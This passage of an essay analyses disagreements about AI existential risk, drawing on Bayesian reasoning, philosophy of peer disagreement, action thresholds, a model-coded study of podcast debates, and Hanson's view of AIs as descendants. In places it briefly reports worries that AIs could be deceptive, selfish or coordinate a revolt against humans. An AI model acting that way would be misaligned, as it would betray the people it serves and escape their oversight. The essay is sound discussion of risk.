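Each value in the last column is the starting probability times the chance beside it, divided by the sum of the three products. For misunderstanding, this is (1/3 × 0.10) / (1/3 × 0.10 + 1/3 × 0.80 + 1/3 × 0.80) = 0.10 / 1.70, or about 6%.

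The result is strong evidence against misunderstanding. It also raises the probability that different values explain the disagreement from 33% to 47%, which is probably why the original argument seems so convincing. But it raises the probability that different priors explain it by the same amount. The two explanations remain equally likely because the result was equally probable under each.

Someone who starts out suspecting values will therefore still suspect them after the test. If you had given values 60%, and priors and misunderstanding 20% each, you would end up at about 73% for values, 24% for priors and 3% for misunderstanding. Values would still be three times as likely as priors. You might feel that the test had confirmed your suspicion, but it only nearly ruled out misunderstanding, which you already thought unlikely.

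You would learn less from an easier test. If people who misunderstand each other had a 30% chance of both passing and still disagreeing, the probability of misunderstanding would be 16%, and values and priors would be at 42% each. The example also leaves out differences in evidence, such as the researcher's ten years of failures. If you add different evidence as a fourth cause, start all four at 25%, and give the new cause a 60% chance of producing the result, then values end up at 35%, priors at 35%, different evidence at 26% and misunderstanding at 4%. That leaves a 65% chance that the explanation is something other than values.

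### When argument runs out

A less mathematical argument also suggests that their values must differ. If two people have answered each other's objections and agree on every fact either can produce, it is hard to see what they could still disagree about except what they care about.

The philosopher Robert Fogelin answers this question in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), starting from an ordinary argument between two shoppers. One wants to pick up the fish last, and the other says they should get the ice cream last so it won't melt. They can argue about this because they agree about so much else, including the local roads and how unpleasant melted ice cream is. They also share ways of settling questions. If two baseball fans disagree about who hit more triples, they look in the record book, and somebody who rejects record books in general is not worth arguing with.

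A deep disagreement lacks this background because the two sides' underlying principles clash. Both sides may be unbiased, consistent and careful. They can answer every ordinary criticism and agree on all the facts, as people on opposite sides of the abortion debate can agree about when a fetus's heart starts beating. Fogelin thinks such disagreements are "not subject to rational resolution", since an argument has to appeal to something both sides accept.

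These principles don't have to be values. Fogelin says in a closing note that he has concentrated on conflicts between systems of belief, and that deep disagreements can also come from different preferences. He borrows Wittgenstein's example of people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. They might want the same things we do, such as a good harvest, but disagree with us about how to find out whether it is coming.

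The Forecasting Research Institute's groups had a milder disagreement of this kind, about how far to trust theoretical arguments. Another such argument wouldn't have helped, however well the skeptics understood it. An observer who saw the skeptics unmoved by an argument for expecting billions of deaths might have concluded that they didn't care about the deaths.

But the groups partly agreed on what would count as evidence. Many of the skeptics would have taken a demonstration of dangerous abilities seriously, so their disagreement was only partly deep in Fogelin's sense.

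Other philosophers doubt that deep disagreements are hopeless. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Richard Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues that people can resolve them rationally. His argument relies on the option of suspending judgment, so two people might settle a dispute by both concluding that they don't know. This is less useful when somebody has to decide whether to release an AI system, because either choice amounts to acting on a view about the risk.

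Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, asks how the two sides could tell that their disagreement was deep. Two people who have run out of arguments may not have thought of the right one yet. Anyone who wants to conclude that a disagreement comes from values has the same problem. If Karnofsky and Soares had stopped before Karnofsky heard a version of the argument he found plausible, they might have thought there was nothing left to say.

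### Should you move toward an opponent who understands you?

If Oliver passes as a pessimist, Paula can no longer assume that he disagrees only because he doesn't understand the argument. Perhaps she should become less sure of the argument.

Philosophers have discussed this as a question about epistemic peers, who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, on which you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own. He argues that otherwise you could decide you were the better judge simply because the other person kept disagreeing with you.

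Elga also gives a more general rule, which Sherman quotes. When you learn that an advisor disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself, before thinking the question through, of being right if the two of you disagreed. Suppose Paula would have given herself a 90% chance of being right in a disagreement with someone who didn't know her arguments, but only 60% against someone who could state them as well as she can. Then her confidence should fall from 90% to 60% when Oliver passes. If she can pass as an optimist, his confidence should fall for the same reason.

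In *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, Worsnip (2014) places David Christensen on Elga's side of the debate and Thomas Kelly on the other. Christensen thinks that when you judge how reliable an opponent is, you should set aside your own reasoning on the disputed question. On this view, Paula may not say, "AI is obviously dangerous, Oliver can't see it, so his judgment must be poor." She needs some other reason to trust herself more, such as a better record of predictions.

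Kelly (2010) gives the steadfast reply in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, objecting that the equal weight view ignores what the original evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of catastrophe. Oliver reads it correctly and says 5%, while Paula misreads it and says 45%. If they split the difference, both will say 25%, and on the equal weight view both will be reasonable, even though Paula's mistake has moved Oliver away from the right answer. Kelly thinks people should weigh all their evidence, including each other's opinions, so whoever read the original evidence correctly may have to move much less.

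In an earlier paper, *The epistemic significance of disagreement*, Kelly goes further and denies that a known disagreement is in itself a good reason for skepticism. He admits that he feels unsettled when many people disagree with him, but he thinks he would lose this feeling if he were more rational.

On this view, Oliver's pass gives Paula no new argument against B. She already knew the optimists' case, which she can state as well as he can, and found it unconvincing. She has learned only that a clear-headed person can understand her reasons and reject them. But Oliver can say all of this too. Kelly is right that at most one of them has read the evidence correctly, but they can't tell which by examining their own reasoning. So Paula should probably shift her view a little toward Oliver's unless she has an independent reason to think him a poor judge, and Kelly's later view allows for such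 a shift.

How far she should move is unclear, because she and Oliver may not be peers. Passing the test shows that Oliver knows her arguments, but not that he has her research experience or good judgment. Machuca points out in *Disagreement* that in real disputes we usually don't know how good our opponent's evidence is, how reliable they generally are, or how well they were thinking on this occasion. Karnofsky faced this problem when he had to decide how much weight to give Christiano's rejection of Soares's intuition.

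Two people who agree to compromise on a probability still have to choose how to average their estimates. At the end of the Institute's project, the median estimate was 20% among concerned participants and 0.12% among skeptics. The ordinary average of those two figures is about 10%. The geometric mean of their odds, which the researchers used when they needed a single probability for a pair, gives about 1.7%. If two people with these estimates would both halt AI development when the risk is above 5%, they should halt it if they use the ordinary average and continue if they use the geometric mean.

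## How would a difference in values show up, and has one been found?

A difference in values is easiest to see when two people agree on the chance of a catastrophe but disagree about whether to halt AI development. Averaging their estimates would not settle the disagreement, because the estimates are already the same.

Suppose a precaution costs C and would avert a harm of size H, and that without the precaution the harm has probability p. On average the precaution saves p × H, so it is worth taking when p × H is greater than C, or

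p > C / H.

The right-hand side is the action threshold. C and H have to be in the same unit, so someone has to decide, for instance, how many years of waiting for new medicines would be as bad as losing humanity's whole future. Evidence can't settle that. (The formula assumes that the precaution always works. If it works only half the time, it saves half as much, and the threshold doubles.)

### A dispute with no factual crux

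In a hypothetical example, Nora and Victor both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. Both think a ten-year halt would prevent it, and they agree about what the world would miss during those ten years. Nora thinks the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the halt, because she counts everyone who might have lived in later centuries. Victor thinks it would be only 10 times as bad, because he mostly counts people alive today, some of whom would die waiting for new medicines. So her threshold for supporting a halt is a 1% chance of catastrophe, and his is 10%. At 5%, the halt would prevent five times as much expected harm as it causes by her estimate, but only half as much by his.

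If they look for a double crux, they won't find a factual one, because they expect all the same things to happen.

New evidence could still end their dispute. If it raised their shared estimate above 10%, Victor would want a halt too. A result slightly more than twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't would be enough, so the evidence wouldn't have to be strong. If the evidence instead lowered their estimate below 1%, Nora would no longer want a halt. That would take a result slightly more than five times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is.

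A dispute that ends when new facts arrive may still have come from a difference in values. The two sides had agreed about the facts all year, and the result ended their argument only because it moved the probability to a level where both sets of values give the same answer. If later news brought it back to 5%, they would start arguing again. Someone who watched them argue for a year and then agree as soon as the result came out would probably conclude, mistakenly, that they had been arguing about facts.

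A cheaper precaution could also end their disagreement. If safety inspections worked as well as a halt and cost a tenth as much, Nora's threshold for them would be 0.1% and Victor's would be 1%, and both would want them. Two people can therefore agree on many cheap precautions without discovering how differently they would treat an expensive one.

### Different probabilities, same policy

People can also mostly agree on what to do while disagreeing widely about the probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's skeptics often regarded their own low estimates as worryingly high. One wrote that the policy response should be the same for a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as for a 25% chance, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold" of being far too high. Another wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

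In the formula, these skeptics have thresholds below 1%, at least for the precautions they had in mind. They would want those precautions whether the risk was 1% or 25%, so people who disagree that much about the probability can still agree on policy.

This can't hold for every precaution, though. Someone who puts the risk at 25% should accept losses of up to a quarter of the harm, while someone with the same values who puts it at 1% should accept only a hundredth. They will disagree about any precaution whose losses fall in between. Keeping AI away from nuclear weapons surely causes losses much smaller than a hundredth of the harm, but a halt lasting several decades might not.

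The skeptic's 1% was also higher than most skeptics' estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which they had spent eight weeks discussing. Their median was 0.12%. If both used a threshold of 0.5%, the median skeptic would reject a precaution that the median concerned participant, whose estimate was 20%, would want. But the skeptic's remark was about a less extreme disaster, the death of 60% of humanity. When the Institute included less extreme disasters and asked about the next thousand years, the median skeptic's estimate was 30%, far above 1%.

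### Two signs of a value crux

Nora and Victor agree on the probabilities but reach opposite verdicts, which is the clearest sign that a disagreement depends on values. Finding this sign in a real dispute requires checking that people agree on all the relevant probabilities, not just the chance of catastrophe, because judging a precaution's downsides and how well it will work also involves prediction.

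Robin Hanson, for example, said in a 2019 interview (AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*) that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk. He argued that people will know more about the problem later, and that whatever they spend on it now they can't spend on something else, or on the same problem when they understand it better. Someone who agrees with Hanson about the danger but expects early research to be useful will have a lower threshold for funding it, even if the two care about exactly the same things.

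One way to isolate a difference in values is to ask both people to assume the same facts. They could suppose, for example, that the risk is 5%, that a halt would certainly prevent the catastrophe, and that its only harm would be to delay new medicines by ten years. If they still disagree about whether to halt, they probably differ in values. If one of them keeps objecting that the halt wouldn't work, the disagreement may be about facts, or that person may be avoiding the question.

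The second sign is a factual crux that changes whenever somebody resolves it. Suppose an optimist opposes a halt but says he would change his mind if AI could make long-term plans. When a pessimist shows him a system that can, he says what really matters is whether AI can act in the physical world. When she shows him a capable robot, he says what matters is whether it can repair itself. She may start to suspect that no fact would change his mind, and that he just doesn't want to give up what AI could bring.

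But he may simply have had several reasons all along and mentioned them one at a time. Liron Shapira, a pessimist who has debated Hanson, met something like this. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, he says that other guests' positions are usually compact enough for him to reconstruct on his own. Hanson's rests on "a whole reinforced lattice" of claims, and when Shapira asked about one of them, Hanson would direct him to a study. Shapira took this as a reason to map out Hanson's position before arguing against it, though a less patient opponent might have taken it for evasion.

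Someone with several reasons should still become less confident as he loses them. If the pessimist with six independent reasons loses three, her estimate should fall from 88% to 47%. If it stays at 88%, those three reasons weren't supporting it. She can also list her reasons in advance to show that she didn't invent later ones to replace those she lost.

Even if she fails both of these tests, her disagreement might come from a prior she can't put into words, or from the opinions of people she trusts, rather than from her values. A crux that keeps changing is therefore weaker evidence of a difference in values than opposite conclusions from facts both sides accept.

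### What podcast guests disagree about

Nora and Victor are easy to diagnose because they are invented. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to diagnose real opponents using interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, which has hosted many well-known optimists and pessimists. The figures here come from a September 2026 revision, which covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

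Three language models did most of the work. Two carried out each step separately, and the third compared their answers and made the final decision. The models first summarized what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. They then broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, adding any unstated premises the argument needed to make sense. They labeled each premise as a factual claim, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment.

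To study disagreements about existential risk, the researchers paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions with each of 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same person. They used the models to check whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions in each of the remaining 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 pairs as incompatible and identified conflicting premises in nearly all of those. They then classified a conflict as a root of the disagreement if it would remain after the two guests settled any one of their other conflicts.

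The table gives the average share of each type. Each type's share of premises serves as the baseline, because its share of conflicts would match if guests were equally likely to clash over any kind of premise. The table also names Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligence, and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who dismisses such fears.

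| Type | Example from the podcast | Premises (baseline) | All conflicts | Root conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | If some AIs go rogue, people can use good ones against them (LeCun) | 28.6% | 36.9% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) | 10.7% | 25.3% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely (Yampolskiy) | 38.6% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
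| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (Andreessen) | 16.6% | 16.1% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science (Andreessen) | 5.5% | 3.1% | 4.0% |

Causal claims and forecasts make up 39% of the premises but about two-thirds of the root conflicts. The guests mostly disagreed about how AI works and what it will do. Evaluative premises were the root of a conflict 5.4 percentage points less often than expected from the baseline (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 7.9).

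Truong and colleagues write that the same conclusions hold if you count all conflicts instead of only the roots. Their figures don't support this for evaluative premises. Among all conflicts, the shortfall is only half a point, and the interval runs from 3.0 points below the baseline to 2.2 above it. Guests clashed over evaluative premises about as often as you would expect from how often they used them. The larger shortfall among the roots appears only after the models classify some conflicts as dependent on others. This can be reasonable, since two people may disagree about whether a halt is desirable only because they disagree about the danger. But classifying conflicts this way takes judgment, and the finding about values depends heavily on it.

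### How reliable is the coding?

In 86.4% of the existential-risk pairs, all three models agreed about whether the guests' conclusions were incompatible. At the next step, the two models that worked separately found the same 74.2% of the conflicts and located 59.9% in exactly the same premises. When they found the same conflict, they gave it the same type 84.6% of the time. In 72.5% of cases, both agreed with the final decision about whether a conflict was a root.

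Agreement between models doesn't show that they are right, because they may share a bias. Truong and colleagues describe earlier research in which language models diagnosed conflicts in short written scenarios nearly as well as people did, but attributed too many of the conflicts to causal beliefs. If the newer models still do this, they would exaggerate the pattern that the study found.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. This is good evidence that the models didn't invent arguments, but the students didn't check how the models classified the conflicts or chose the roots.

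The shortfall in evaluative roots is small enough that misclassification could explain it. It would disappear if about 6% of the roots that the models assigned to other types were really evaluative and the models made no mistakes in the other direction. The main finding is much harder to overturn, because even then evaluative premises would account for only about one root in six.

### Would the study have noticed Nora and Victor?

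Speakers often leave their values unstated, so a study of what they say could miss a conflict of values. Truong and colleagues answer that their models filled in unstated premises, including 42.5% of the evaluative premises they found. They also point out that the method can find values when they matter. When they applied it to arguments about AI and human relationships, evaluative premises made up 29.6% of the root conflicts. In one pair, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, argued that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her evidence but thought real human contact was preferable. The models classified all three of their conflicts as evaluative.

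So the method can detect some differences in values, but it could still miss one like Nora and Victor's. LeCun and Yampolskiy are the study's main example of a dispute about existential risk. The models found seven conflicts between them, of which three were roots. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy doesn't. LeCun thinks good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and Yampolskiy replies that an existential disaster leaves no second chance. They also disagree about whether people's past success in finding countermeasures is evidence about a danger that nobody could recover from.

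Truong and colleagues comment that this isn't a clash of values, because LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. That is probably true, but it doesn't follow from the 23 premises that the models extracted from the two arguments, because none of them is evaluative. Two people who both consider extinction unacceptable can still have different thresholds, as Nora and Victor do. To find such a difference, someone would have to ask each person what they would give up to avoid a 5% risk. LeCun and Yampolskiy were arguing about how serious and controllable the danger is, so they had little reason to mention what they would give up.

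The evaluative category also includes more than values in the ordinary sense. Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof is a standard of evidence, and someone could share it while caring about the future as much as Yudkowsky does. When the models gave a conflict a label outside the five types, the researchers reclassified it as evaluative if it was about what counts as valid evidence. They acknowledge that their system has no separate category for such disagreements. If other conflicts of this kind were also labeled evaluative, the share that came from moral values was lower than 11.1%.

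As further support, Truong and colleagues cite the Forecasting Research Institute's project, where the main differences were again about causes and forecasts. But the project's main question asked for a probability, and two people with different values and the same expectations would have given the same answer. The project was therefore not a good way to find differences in values.

### Would AI successors be our descendants?

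Hanson has proposed a difference that does look like one of values. He held a series of conversations about AI risk, many with people more worried than he was, including Yampolskiy and Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype who funds AI safety research. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (Hanson, 2023), he says the best single explanation he can find for the variety of opinion is that "some of us 'other' the AIs more". He means that people differ in how strongly they favor humans over AIs, much as they differ in how strongly they favor their own nation over foreigners.

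Hanson starts with the future without AI. Human values have changed enormously over history, and he expects them to keep changing, probably faster. Our distant descendants would therefore have values and ways of thinking that we would find strange. They would become more capable than us and take over our positions of power, perhaps violently. Most people accept this, or at least don't try to prevent it, so Hanson asks why they should worry more when the descendants are AIs. He expects early AIs to share many of our habits and values because people will build them to do human jobs. He expects their values to drift later, as ours would have anyway. He compares creating AIs to settling other planets.

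He suspects that the urge to side with humans is a mistake. In his view, evolution gave us a tendency to favor certain groups that helped us reproduce, and we apply it too broadly when we favor whatever feels most like us. He admits that being on the autistic spectrum may make him more tolerant of unfamiliar kinds of minds, but he doesn't think this makes him wrong.

Hanson's evidence is that people who favor humans also tend to expect AIs to be more selfish and deceptive, to change faster, and to be better at coordinating a revolt. He finds these correlations puzzling unless partiality explains them, although he accepts that seeing AIs as different can also make people favor humans.

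A shared prior could produce the same pattern. Someone who reasons from what happened to other animals when humans surpassed them will expect powerful AIs to be dangerous in several ways, and may side with humans as a result. Hanson's conversations can't distinguish between the two explanations. He also chose the guests and judged what they thought himself.

One of Hanson's readers argued for a difference in values, writing that Hanson doesn't seem to deny that AI will eventually replace biological humans, but doesn't mind because he sees the AIs as descendants. If Hanson and a pessimist both expected this replacement and only the pessimist minded, their disagreement would pass the first test for a value crux.

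Another reader replied on the pessimists' behalf that Hanson assumes future AIs will have values, while pessimists fear an optimizing process with no values at all. The reader asked whether Hanson would be content with a world of automated factories that went on building self-driving cars after everyone had died. A third reader, who worries about such a future, would be sorry if people a thousand years from now had exactly our values, since that would mean they had learned nothing. But this reader thinks that AIs could have a far wider range of goals than humans have ever had, and that most of those goals would make for a terrible world.

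These replies turn much of the dispute back into a factual one about what AIs will be like. You could test how much of it is factual by asking each side to suppose its predictions about AIs are wrong. Would Hanson still call the AIs descendants if they felt nothing and only built cars? Would the pessimists still object if the AIs were conscious, curious and kind, and had inherited most of what we care about?

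His readers would not all answer the second question the same way. One wrote that they would welcome the end of humanity if they could be sure that its successors would be conscious and able to reflect on themselves, so this reader's crux is largely factual. Another wrote that someone who cares about humans as such would see it as just as great a failure if all their descendants copied their minds into computers and then killed themselves as if AI turned them into paperclips. No discovery about AI minds would reassure a person like that. These two readers do seem to differ in their values.

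Hanson says that even if he felt much more partial to humans, it would still seem far too early for strong regulation, because the arguments for an imminent catastrophe require too many unlikely things to happen together. He already supports some cheap precautions, such as insurance against robots taking most jobs and a rule that companies train AI only on secure operating systems. By his own account, then, partiality isn't his crux about regulation. A pessimist who wanted to change Hanson's mind would have to argue about how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could come.
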